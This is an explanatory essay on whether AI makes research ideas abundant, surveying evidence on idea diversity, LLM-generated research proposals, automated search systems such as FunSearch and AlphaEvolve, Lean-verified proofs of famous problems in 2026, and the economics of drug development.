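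Nobody built any of these products, so the ratings measure how appealing the written descriptions were. Kornish and Ulrich found that such ratings predict sales, which is some reason to trust them, but people had thought of all the products in that study, and the ratings may not predict sales for machine-generated ideas. LLMs are also trained on a great deal of text about consumer goods, so the results may not hold for other subjects. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to how large the difference is today.

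### Variety within a pool of ideas

Someone looking for one excellent product wants ideas that differ from each other, but ratings of individual ideas don't measure how much they differ. Researchers measure this by using a language model to turn each idea's description into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, and comparing the vectors' directions. Two ideas with the same meaning have a similarity of 1, while unrelated ideas score near 0. *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) gives an example in which a self-heating mug and a desk lamp score 0.36, and two travel sewing kits score 0.82. The paper counts any pair at 0.8 or above as the same idea.

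Terwiesch and colleagues define the diversity of a pool as 1 minus the average similarity between its ideas. Each pool in the table contains 100 ideas, except the students', which has 200.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, 25 ideas each | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, with a random persona for each session | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 0.756 |
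| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 0.752 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024), ordinary prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.585 |
| GPT-4o, told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

No single model matched the students under an ordinary prompt, but a mixture of models from four companies came close enough that the difference could be due to chance. Most newer models produced more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, though o3-mini was an exception and repeatedly proposed desk organizers. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because GPT-4o often responded by adding a scent.

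The last row is perhaps the most worrying for innovation as a whole. A model writing a long list can avoid repeating ideas already on it, but in a fresh session it tends to begin with similar ideas. Thousands of people who each ask the same model for one idea would therefore tend to get similar answers. Personas help because they change which ideas the model proposes first, so people who describe their own circumstances may get more varied answers than this experiment suggests.

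The lost variety may not have mattered much in this case. Raters tended to prefer other ideas to student ideas that were very different from anything GPT-4 had proposed, and students and GPT-4 produced equal numbers of ideas that were both popular and novel. But people judging an unfamiliar product from a paragraph may well underrate it, as Boudreau's evaluators did with novel research proposals.

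Because machine ideas cost so little, a company could make up for low variety by generating more of them. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this by finding the closest match to each of the 200 student ideas in a growing pool of ideas from GPT-4o. The average distance to the closest match (1 minus the similarity) was 0.546 with 100 machine ideas and 0.478 with 1,000, and it was still falling. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

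They describe this as almost reaching human-level coverage, which seems to overstate the result. A distance of 0.478 means a similarity of 0.52, which is closer to the similarity between the mug and the lamp than to that between the two sewing kits. If every further tenfold increase in the number of ideas brought the same gain, GPT-4o would have to produce more than ten million ideas before the average student idea had a near-duplicate among them. A second group of students would also fail to match every idea from the first, so the fair comparison is between how close GPT-4o comes and how close those students would come.

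The number of distinct ideas one prompt can produce is also limited. Meincke and colleagues estimated this limit for a version of GPT-4 from how often ideas were repeated, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond from the share of marked fish in a second catch. The estimate was about 3,700 ideas for a simple prompt and 4,700 for one that had the model draft short ideas, vary them and only then write them up. Both figures are large for one product category and exceed the roughly 3,000 ideas that Kornish and Ulrich estimated for open-ended consumer products from human submissions. But the limit suggests that changing the prompt or model may eventually add more new ideas than generating another thousand with the same prompt and model.

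### Sameness across models

Jiang and colleagues argued in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that different companies' models have roughly the same ideas. If so, switching models would add little variety. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed just two main clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and the rest included a sculptor, a pickpocket, a train and a glacier. In data they obtained from the original team, covering 43 models, the river made up 90.2% of the answers and weaving 3.3%. One idea dominated, but the models occasionally produced others. A model that already does this can produce alternatives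 more often when asked, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably raised diversity. They also found that time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

Their second criticism concerns what counts as similar. Jiang and colleagues treated a similarity of 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that among pairs of answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20% to 32% also exceed 0.8, because they share a topic and a format. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after correcting for this. Nobody had collected human answers for comparison, and people might well choose the river too.

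In the product experiments, which had a human baseline, ideas from a mixture of four companies' models were about as varied as the students' ideas. The models evidently tended to produce different ideas from one another, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they all produce much the same ones, at least for product ideas and models released up to early 2025.

When searchers have similar ideas, their number overstates how much they explore. Adding more of Price's blindfolded apple pickers helps only if they reach in different directions. If a hundred laboratories ask one model what to try next and follow its first suggestion, they may all run the same experiment. They would get the result sooner and confirm it more times than necessary, but leave other ideas untested.

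### Research ideas before and after testing

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford compared an LLM's research ideas with those of experts in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey, calls their study an influential baseline. More than 100 researchers took part, some writing ideas and others reviewing them without knowing whether a person or the LLM had produced them. The reviewers gave the LLM's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84.

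The LLM had first generated about 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct. By the best-of-*N* calculation, this duplication lowers the expected quality of the best idea from 3.6 standard deviations above average to 2.7.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the same team (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) recruited 43 experienced researchers to carry out a sample of the ideas. Each was randomly assigned one idea on a topic that researcher had chosen. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system that used the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. They could change experimental details but not the method. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from, and scored them from 1 to 10.

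| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | LLM ideas, before | LLM ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the ideas were tried, the overall score fell by 1.98 for the LLM's ideas and by 0.63 for the experts'. The LLM's ideas had scored higher than the experts' on every measure beforehand and scored lower on every measure afterwards. With only 43 projects, the final difference could be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that the LLM's ideas were worse. The larger fall for the LLM's ideas is statistically significant, so reviewers had overrated the LLM's proposals and not the experts'.

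Selection accuracy was low even though skilled people read the proposals carefully. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for excitement about the LLM's ideas the correlation was moderately negative. A funder who ranked the proposals by their scores before execution would have favoured the LLM's ideas and gained nothing by it.

Forbidding changes to the method kept the comparison fair but made the projects less realistic. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, observe that the idea in a published paper is rarely the one the project began with, because researchers revise it as results come in. They also showed a judge 26 pairs of ideas, each containing the version researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. The judge preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to the literature didn't prevent that. This result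 is weaker evidence than the execution experiment, since some of the rewrites might have turned out better if anyone had tried them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and the scores of current models' ideas may fall less when people carry them out. The difficulty of judging a proposal from its text is less likely to change, and it affects much of the newer research. *DeepInnovator* (2026), for example, describes a model whose training data included 1,012 research ideas from published papers. According to *AI for Auto-Research*, the model won 80% to 94% of its comparisons with leading models. *IdeaAnchor* (2026) found that training on published papers improved the creative part of a proposal, while retrieving literature mainly added detail. These comparisons were between written proposals, and *IdeaAnchor* notes that good scores may not hold up when the ideas are carried out.

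### Systems that try out their own ideas

In computer science, an AI system can often run the experiments itself, which gives a direct measure of how many of its ideas work. The largest count comes from DeepScientist, a system by Weng and colleagues. According to *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), the system generated about 5,000 distinct ideas and tested about 1,100 of them. Of those tested, 21 led to advances, or roughly one in fifty.

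One advance per 240 ideas is close to the one commercial success per 300 submitted ideas in Stevens and Burley's table, though a better benchmark result is much easier to achieve than a profitable product. *Jr. AI Scientist* needed only about ten ideas for each success, because it aimed only to improve on a given paper and analysed that paper's weaknesses first. Even so, it lists the amount of computing needed to find a working idea among the main risks of such projects, and says that university laboratories often can't test ideas on a large scale.

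A system can also learn from the results of its earlier ideas. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 two AI research problems and built software to run the models' ideas automatically. In each round, a model read the results so far, then proposed variations on the successful ideas and some entirely new ones.

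Within ten rounds, the best machine-generated method for teaching mathematics to a small language model raised the model's accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. The machine-generated method simplified a standard technique and carefully tuned its settings, which was useful but hardly a conceptual advance. On a second problem, training a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible, the machines cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. The human record, set by experts competing publicly, was about 2.1 minutes.

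With GPT-5, three rounds of this feedback-guided search gave clearly better results than the best of 240 ideas proposed without feedback, using the same number of tests. This supports the view that AI will raise the quality of ideas as well as the quantity, at least where tests are quick. But only Claude Opus 4.5 kept improving over the rounds, while the other two models soon levelled off.

Si and colleagues also tried to build the lessons into a model permanently by training a smaller one, Qwen3-30B, with rewards for ideas that performed well. On the mathematics problem, the average accuracy of its ideas rose from about 25% to 34%, with failed runs counted as zero, but the best idea in each round did not improve. On the other problem, 51 of its first 128 ideas were versions of two simple tricks, and by the end 119 of 128 were. The reward had taught the model to produce safe ideas. The higher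 average was little use here because a search depends on its best idea. This was only one training method on one fairly small model. A reward for variety or for rare successes might do better, although the team's brief attempts at something similar showed no clear gains.

### Can LLMs make conceptual leaps?

The experiments so far concern ordinary ideas, such as a better sewing kit or a faster training method. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper by a Google DeepMind researcher, argues that LLMs are structurally incapable of producing ideas that found new theories.

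Zahavy borrows the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. Deduction is working out what follows from known rules, induction is finding a rule that fits many observations, and abduction is inventing an explanation for something surprising. Zahavy thinks LLMs have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but have no mechanism for abduction.

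Zahavy's example is general relativity. When Einstein started on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fit the data extremely well. The only known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on a hypothetical planet, Vulcan. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no error to reduce. Einstein began with a thought experiment about a falling observer, which led him to the idea that acceleration mimics gravity. Zahavy believes the thought experiment drew on physical experience that text cannot provide, and he proposes giving AI systems realistic simulations of the world. He accepts that an LLM given Einstein's assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory.

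Taken literally, the claim about abduction is too broad. A mechanic who hears a rattle and suspects a loose bracket is using abduction, and LLMs make guesses like that all the time. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls Zahavy's limit debatable because laboratory tests have confirmed some predictions from hypotheses by the AI system Co-Scientist. But such hypotheses use existing concepts to explain something new, whereas Zahavy's example required new concepts. His argument is therefore best read as a claim about what Boden calls transformational creativity.

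Einstein also had more to work from than the orbit of Mercury. Newton's gravity acts instantly at a distance, which clashed with the newer theory of electromagnetic fields. Zahavy concedes that an AI system could find that contradiction by searching the literature, but he denies that it could choose the right new axioms to resolve it. This claim is narrower than the title suggests, and one historical case is not enough to establish it.

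*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) tries to make the dispute testable by breaking a jump into four steps. It tests the first two, which are giving up the usual answer when the stated conditions rule it out and finding the one answer that fits. Several models did both. But the experimenters supplied the conditions, whereas Einstein had to work out which conditions a new theory of gravity should meet.

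Other papers accept Zahavy's question but offer different explanations. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) argues that a jump starts when a theory's old rules become too hard to maintain. This fits the ether, the supposed medium for light, which physicists had been defending with ever more contrived explanations. It fits gravity in 1907 less well, since Newton's rules were still easy to maintain. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) argues that no single one of Peirce's three kinds of inference can account for new mathematics, and describes four ways it arises.

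*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) places discoveries among the conjectures that the data make plausible but do not settle. Some of those conjectures are false, and the paper argues mathematically for a limit on how many discoveries a model can make for each such falsehood it asserts. If that is right, a model more willing to assert such conjectures would need more testing.

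Even if LLMs can't make such leaps, they could speed up much research, because most of it explores existing frameworks. But the gains might shrink as each framework is used up, and people would still have to come up with new ones.

### Telling a leap from a recombination

*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) suggests giving an AI system all the scientific data available up to 1905 and testing whether it can discover special relativity. A model that patched the ether theory again would be recombining existing ideas. If it instead gave up the idea of a single universal time and predicted that moving clocks run slow, it would have dropped an assumption behind nearly everything it had read.

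An ordinary LLM can't be tested this way because its training data includes texts about Einstein. Someone would have to train a model only on texts from before the cut-off date, and write the prompt without hinting at which assumption was wrong. The model would also have to choose one theory, or a short list, before being given any later evidence. Otherwise it could generate a million theories and get credit for one it had no reason to prefer.

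Special relativity may be too easy a case. Much of the mathematics was already in print by 1905. Henri Poincaré had discussed the altered time of a moving observer but treated it as fictitious, and Einstein's contribution was to treat it as real. General relativity, with a cut-off in 1907, would be a harder and clearer test, because far fewer of the pieces were available to combine.

The test should also include cases where the old theory was right. Urbain Le Verrier calculated that an unseen planet must be disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers discovered Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's drift, but it did not exist. A machine that always rejected the accepted theory would therefore do well on Mercury but fail on Uranus.

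If a model passed several such tests, its success would be hard to explain as recombination. A failure would be harder to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1907 than today's models train on, and the model might have failed only because it was trained on too little physics.

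## Mathematics and algorithms, where a computer can check the ideas

In the Stanford execution experiment, a researcher needed about a hundred hours to find out whether one idea worked. A computer can often check a new algorithm or geometric construction in seconds, which makes mathematics and algorithm design a good test of the two arguments. Where checking has been quick for decades, a surplus of good ideas could not have lasted, because people could have tried them all. If output jumps when machines start proposing ideas, good ideas were probably scarce.

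### A search loop with an automatic checker

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, paired an LLM with an automatic checker. One of its targets was the cap set problem. The points in this problem are all the strings of *n* digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2, arranged in a grid whose edges wrap around. The goal is to choose as many points as possible with no three on a line. FunSearch looked for a short program that ranks the points. A fixed routine then went through them in that order, adding each point to the set unless it would complete a line.

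Each round of the search had four steps:

1. The LLM received two earlier programs that had scored well and wrote a new version.
2. A computer ran the new program to build a set of points.
3. A checker counted the points, which gave the program its score. The system discarded programs that crashed or broke the rules.
4. The system stored the new program and drew the next two examples from the store, favouring high scores.

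FunSearch could work even if the LLM was wrong most of the time, because the checker caught failures with very little computation. Sutton says ordinary generative AI lacks this evaluation step. FunSearch also kept its programs in several separate stores, so a weaker line of programs could develop for a while before competing with the strongest.

After roughly a million proposals, FunSearch found a set of 512 points for strings of eight digits, beating the previous record of 496. It also made the largest improvement in 20 years to the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow as *n* increases, as DeBardeleben (2026) notes in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*. Still, the proven growth factor per extra digit rose only from 2.2180 to 2.2202, and the true value could be as high as 2.756. FunSearch also produced a more practical result, new rules for packing items as they arrive into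 as few containers as possible.

AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, works on whole programs of up to hundreds of lines. Its best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, which are grids of numbers. The method students learn takes 64 multiplications, and one that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Google DeepMind also tried the system on more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known solution in about three quarters of them and beat it in about a fifth.

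AlphaEvolve needed thousands of proposals where FunSearch had needed millions. Some of this reduction required more testing, since AlphaEvolve could spend hours on a single test. But it also used stronger LLMs, and a thousandfold drop in the number of proposals suggests that the average proposal had become much better.

### Checking proofs with Lean

A set of points is easy to score, but a proof has to be right at every step, and a human referee may need months to check a long one. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs as code. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. Translating proofs into Lean by hand takes so much work that mathematicians have done it for only a small part of their subject. LLMs can now do much of the translation.

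A yes-or-no verdict guides a search less well than a score, because a proof with one gap gets the same verdict as a hopeless one. Systems can get more guidance by dividing a proof into smaller results, called lemmas, and keeping the ones that pass.

Passing the check shows that the statement in the code is true, but someone still has to confirm that it is the statement people meant. The written proof that comes with the code may also be wrong even if the code is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, and the code passed. Anyone who saw only that result might have thought the faulty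 proof was sound.

### Records, manuscripts and failures

The degree–diameter problem is to find the largest network in which each node has a limited number of links and can reach any other node in a limited number of steps. With at most three links per node and two steps, the largest network has ten nodes. For most larger cases nobody knows the maximum size, so mathematicians maintain a table of the largest networks found for 126 combinations of links and steps.

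DeBardeleben counted 192 record replacements in the table's log for 2026 up to 7 October, affecting 80 of the 126 entries. Each entry that changed was replaced 2.4 times on average, so contributors must have beaten many of the new records within months. He warns that the log for earlier years is incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI caused the increase. The count also doesn't measure how much bigger the new networks are, since a tiny improvement counts the same as a large one.

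A clearer case is an AI-generated disproof that OpenAI published in May 2026, together with remarks by nine mathematicians. It disproves a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart and conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than *n*.

The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. An unreleased model produced them when given about 4,000 open problems. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's paid service for hard questions. If each family counts as one solved problem, the success rate was about 9%.

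OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, because a sign error had invalidated one manuscript's argument and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised fourteen more, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Three out of 722 is a poor estimate of the error rate, because specialists have had little time to read the rest. Only about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

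Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell how hard the list was. Other evidence suggests lower success rates. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that AI tools had helped to solve about 50 of the roughly 1,100 problems in a public collection of Erdős's questions, while some 600 remained open. But systematic attempts succeeded on only 1% or 2% of problems. Almost all of the 50 had attracted hardly any published work, and a typical solution combined an obscure technique with another known result. Like Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, these answers had gone unnoticed because few people had looked for them.

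### Four claims about famous problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems. Mathematicians had solved only one of them before 2026. Four announcements since September concern three of the others.

| Claim | Announced in 2026 | State of the checking in late November |
|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations can break down if an outside force drives the fluid | 8 September | Lean proof published; it differs from the written one |
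| Yang–Mills theory has a sound mathematical basis | 26 October | Five physicists accept the Lean proof; written proof unpublished |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true | 20 November | Lean specialists certify the proof; nobody has read all of it |
| The Navier–Stokes equations can break down without an outside force | 20 November | Incomplete, because a data file is missing |

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow could reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations would no longer describe the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. The company started its model on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems on 1 September, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). As many as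 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and the Lean version of the proof, which a computer can check, took another 17 hours.

Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed that the proof was technically correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. Bastounis and colleagues found that the argument in the Lean code differs in places from the one in the paper. In one lemma, for instance, the paper needs four extra derivatives to control a quantity, while the code needs five. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times) reports that Hansen still thinks the code proves the result, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem therefore seems to hold, but the written proof needs to be checked as carefully as any other.

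The Clay institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". Its prize rules require a solution to have been published for at least two years and to be generally accepted. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

OpenAI began its work after hearing rumours of a breakthrough and made its announcement hours after Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released AI-assisted results on related equations. Buckmaster has asked whether OpenAI's system drew on the pair's drafts, and OpenAI denies that it did. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next prize problem to be solved. The episode resembles a multiple discovery, and OpenAI's system may have brought the answer forward by a few years at most.

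On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed to have solved the version without an outside force. Their paper depends on numerical data they have not yet released, so nobody else can fully check it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge released a proof he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem matched the standard Lean formulation of the hypothesis. Several proof checkers, some written by third parties in other programming languages, had accepted the proof.

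Alpöge had chosen the approach, but he wrote that Claude then "far outpaced" him and that he did not yet fully understand the parts it had worked out. The written version runs to more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly seven years to read at a hundred pages a day.

### Tao's claim that ideas are almost free

Tao had argued in March that AI has made generating ideas almost effortless, as the internet did with communication. In Patel's podcast interview *Terence Tao*, he said that people can now produce thousands of theories about a single problem. In his view, the bottleneck has therefore moved to verifying the theories and judging which ones advance a subject. Journals already report a flood of machine-written submissions.

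His main example is Johannes Kepler, who worked out how the planets move. Kepler first believed that the five regular solids, such as the cube, fitted between the orbits of the six known planets. He tested this against the observations of Tycho Brahe, a Danish astronomer who had spent decades measuring planetary positions about ten times more precisely than anyone before him. The theory was wrong by about 10%. Kepler tried other ideas for years before he found that the orbits were ellipses. Patel compared Kepler to an LLM with its randomness turned up. Tao replied that Brahe deserves celebration too, because Kepler could not have got his results without the extra decimal place of precision in Brahe's data.

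But the example also supports the other side. Brahe had the data for years and never thought of ellipses. He preferred a system in which the Sun went round the Earth. The discovery needed both the measurements and someone persistent and inventive enough to explain them.

A small set of data can also make a bad idea look right. Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year, was based on only six planets. Johann Bode later promoted a rule for the planets' distances that was based on similarly few. The rule seemed to pass two strong tests when astronomers discovered Uranus and then the asteroid Ceres at about the distances it gave. Then they discovered Neptune, which was far from its predicted distance, and the rule turned out to be a coincidence. Until then, a checker that measured only how well a formula fitted the known planets would probably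 have accepted Bode's rule.

A search can also make the opposite mistake and discard a good idea because it doesn't yet score well. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, but Tao says his theory predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one, which astronomers had been adjusting for over a thousand years. Some historians think the two were about equally accurate. In either case, a search that kept only the best predictor would have had no reason to keep Copernicus's theory, and Kepler would have had nothing to improve. FunSearch's separate stores give weaker candidates some protection, but only for a limited number of rounds, whereas Kepler's ellipses came more than sixty years after Copernicus's book.

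### What had been scarce

The evidence from networks and other constructions counts against the abundance argument. A computer could have checked a better degree–diameter network decades ago, so easier testing can't explain the many records set in 2026. If AI was the cause, it must have supplied better candidates or searched through many more of them, and in either case people did not already have the answers.

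The Navier–Stokes run also supports this. Finding the proof took 88 of the 105 hours, so instant formalization would have made the project only 1.2 times as fast, while instant discovery would have made it about six times as fast. OpenAI said the work used about 130 billion tokens (the pieces of words that LLMs produce) and millions of dollars' worth of computing. Tao's description therefore fits an AI's suggestions, which cost almost nothing, but not this proof. He also said that when a proof has a hole that standard methods can't fill, chasing an AI's suggestions often wastes more time than it saves.

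He was also sceptical about leaving the hardest problems entirely to machines, and thought people working with powerful AI tools had a better chance. The Riemann proof came about roughly that way. The Navier–Stokes proof is a counterexample, although OpenAI's agents first practised on easier problems and worked on a question that mathematicians were already close to answering.

OpenAI's model proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme except that it was very complicated. He thinks ten people like Balaban would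 have finished it by the 1990s. If so, the main idea had existed for forty years, and progress was held up by a shortage of people able to carry it out, rather than of ideas or testing. Hanson could claim this as a case where follow-through mattered more than inspiration, but it fits the acceleration argument at least as well, since AI did the work that too few people could do.

Tao's claim about what happens after a proof passes is better supported. Lean specialists certified 17 million lines in a day, but nobody knows how long it will take to understand them. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of OpenAI's manuscripts in his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and one of the thirty had a Lean proof. He expects mathematicians to take time to accept the results. Computers have made checking formal proofs much faster, but people still have to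 read the results to decide which ones matter.

The gains so far don't settle whether output will keep rising, because each was a one-off that depended on progress in AI. Tao compares current AI tools to machines that can jump two metres in a dark mountain range. They quickly reach the top of every wall below that height, then stop until someone builds a machine that jumps higher. By March, three separate attempts to run leading models on all the open Erdős problems had produced no further solutions by AI alone. OpenAI's autumn results came from a stronger model, and nothing in the record so far suggests that the mathematics itself produced the better models.

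### Solving problems and choosing them

People posed all the famous problems in this record. A checker can confirm an answer but cannot measure how worthwhile the question was. For example, OpenAI's system proved the two of the four official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that allow an outside force. Howlett describes this as a controversial loophole in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*. The proofs met the stated conditions but left open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force.

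Mathematicians also value a hard problem for the methods they expect to invent while solving it. Few of them doubted the Riemann hypothesis, and many theorems already assumed it. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, in Hindustan Times, quotes James Maynard of Oxford as saying, "We really wanted to know why it was true." A certified proof makes those theorems secure, but if its 17 million lines also contain a new method that works elsewhere, someone still has to find it. Tao thinks this is feasible, because Lean lets people study each lemma separately and other AI systems can help shorten the proof. Alpöge expects most of the argument to turn out to be unnecessary.

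Practical consequences are harder to find. Witten thinks the Yang–Mills proof is unlikely to change how physicists work. OpenAI's claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, announced the same day, might matter more. The hypothesis says that certain problems have no fast algorithm, and many computer scientists have built on it. But a disproof shows only that this limit doesn't exist, and programmers would still need algorithms fast enough to use.

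There is one hint that machines have begun to choose questions. Several mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model posed some of the problems it solved, because the questions were so specific or ran so strongly against expert opinion. OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, it will take time to learn whether the questions were good. Tao points out that an idea's value depends partly on what other people later build on it. Deep learning, the method behind today's LLMs, was a niche subject for many years before its value became clear.

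## Medicine and materials, where ideas must be tested in the physical world

Lean can check a long proof in hours, but nobody can learn that quickly whether a drug slows a disease that develops over ten years. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate takes almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. The abundance argument should therefore be strongest in laboratories and clinics.

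### From a hypothesis to an approved drug

A drug project usually starts with a hypothesis that acting on one molecule in the body, the target, will help people with a certain disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target and adjust it until the body can absorb and tolerate it. Safety tests in animals are followed by three phases of human trials. Phase I tests for a safe dose, usually in a few dozen volunteers. Phase II gives the first real evidence of whether the drug works, often in a hundred patients or more. Phase III compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

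| Stage | Years | Share of candidates that pass | Cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and refining a compound | 4.5 | 51% | $14 million |
| Safety tests in animals | 1 | 69% | $5 million |
| Phase I | 2.3 | 52% | $25 million |
| Phase II | 3.6 | 29% | $59 million |
| Phase III | 3.3 | 58% | $255 million |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 | 91% | $40 million |

No single study covers the whole path. The figures for the first two stages and the cost of the review come from a 2010 paper by Steven Paul and colleagues. The trade group BIO compiled the other times and success rates for 2011 to 2020, and Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated the trial costs in 2016.

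The whole path takes about 16 years. Of 100 drugs that enter Phase I, 52 reach Phase II, 15 reach Phase III, and about eight reach the market. DiMasi's team put the total at $2.6 billion for each approved drug, including the cost of failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same figure. In 2020, Olivier Wouters and colleagues estimated a median of about $1 billion, using a different sample of companies.

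The table has no row for thinking of the hypothesis because that takes so little of the time. Even if AI could find and refine a compound instantly, the path would shrink only from 16 years to 11.5, a speed-up of 1.4 times. But Phase II, the first serious test of the original hypothesis, has the lowest pass rate of any stage. Companies have plenty of hypotheses, but too few are right. Doubling the Phase II pass rate would double the number of approved drugs from the same number of Phase I trials.

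### More candidates, fewer drugs

Drug companies have already seen an enormous increase in the number of candidate drugs they can make and test. In the 1980s and 1990s, combinatorial chemistry raised the number of compounds one chemist could make in a year by perhaps 800 times. Robots then made it about ten times cheaper to screen compounds against a target. Yet a 2012 paper by Jack Scannell, an industry analyst, and his colleagues showed that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, as Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* recounts. By 2010 it had fallen roughly a hundredfold after inflation. Scannell's team named the trend Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards, because computer chips had improved so steadily over the same decades.

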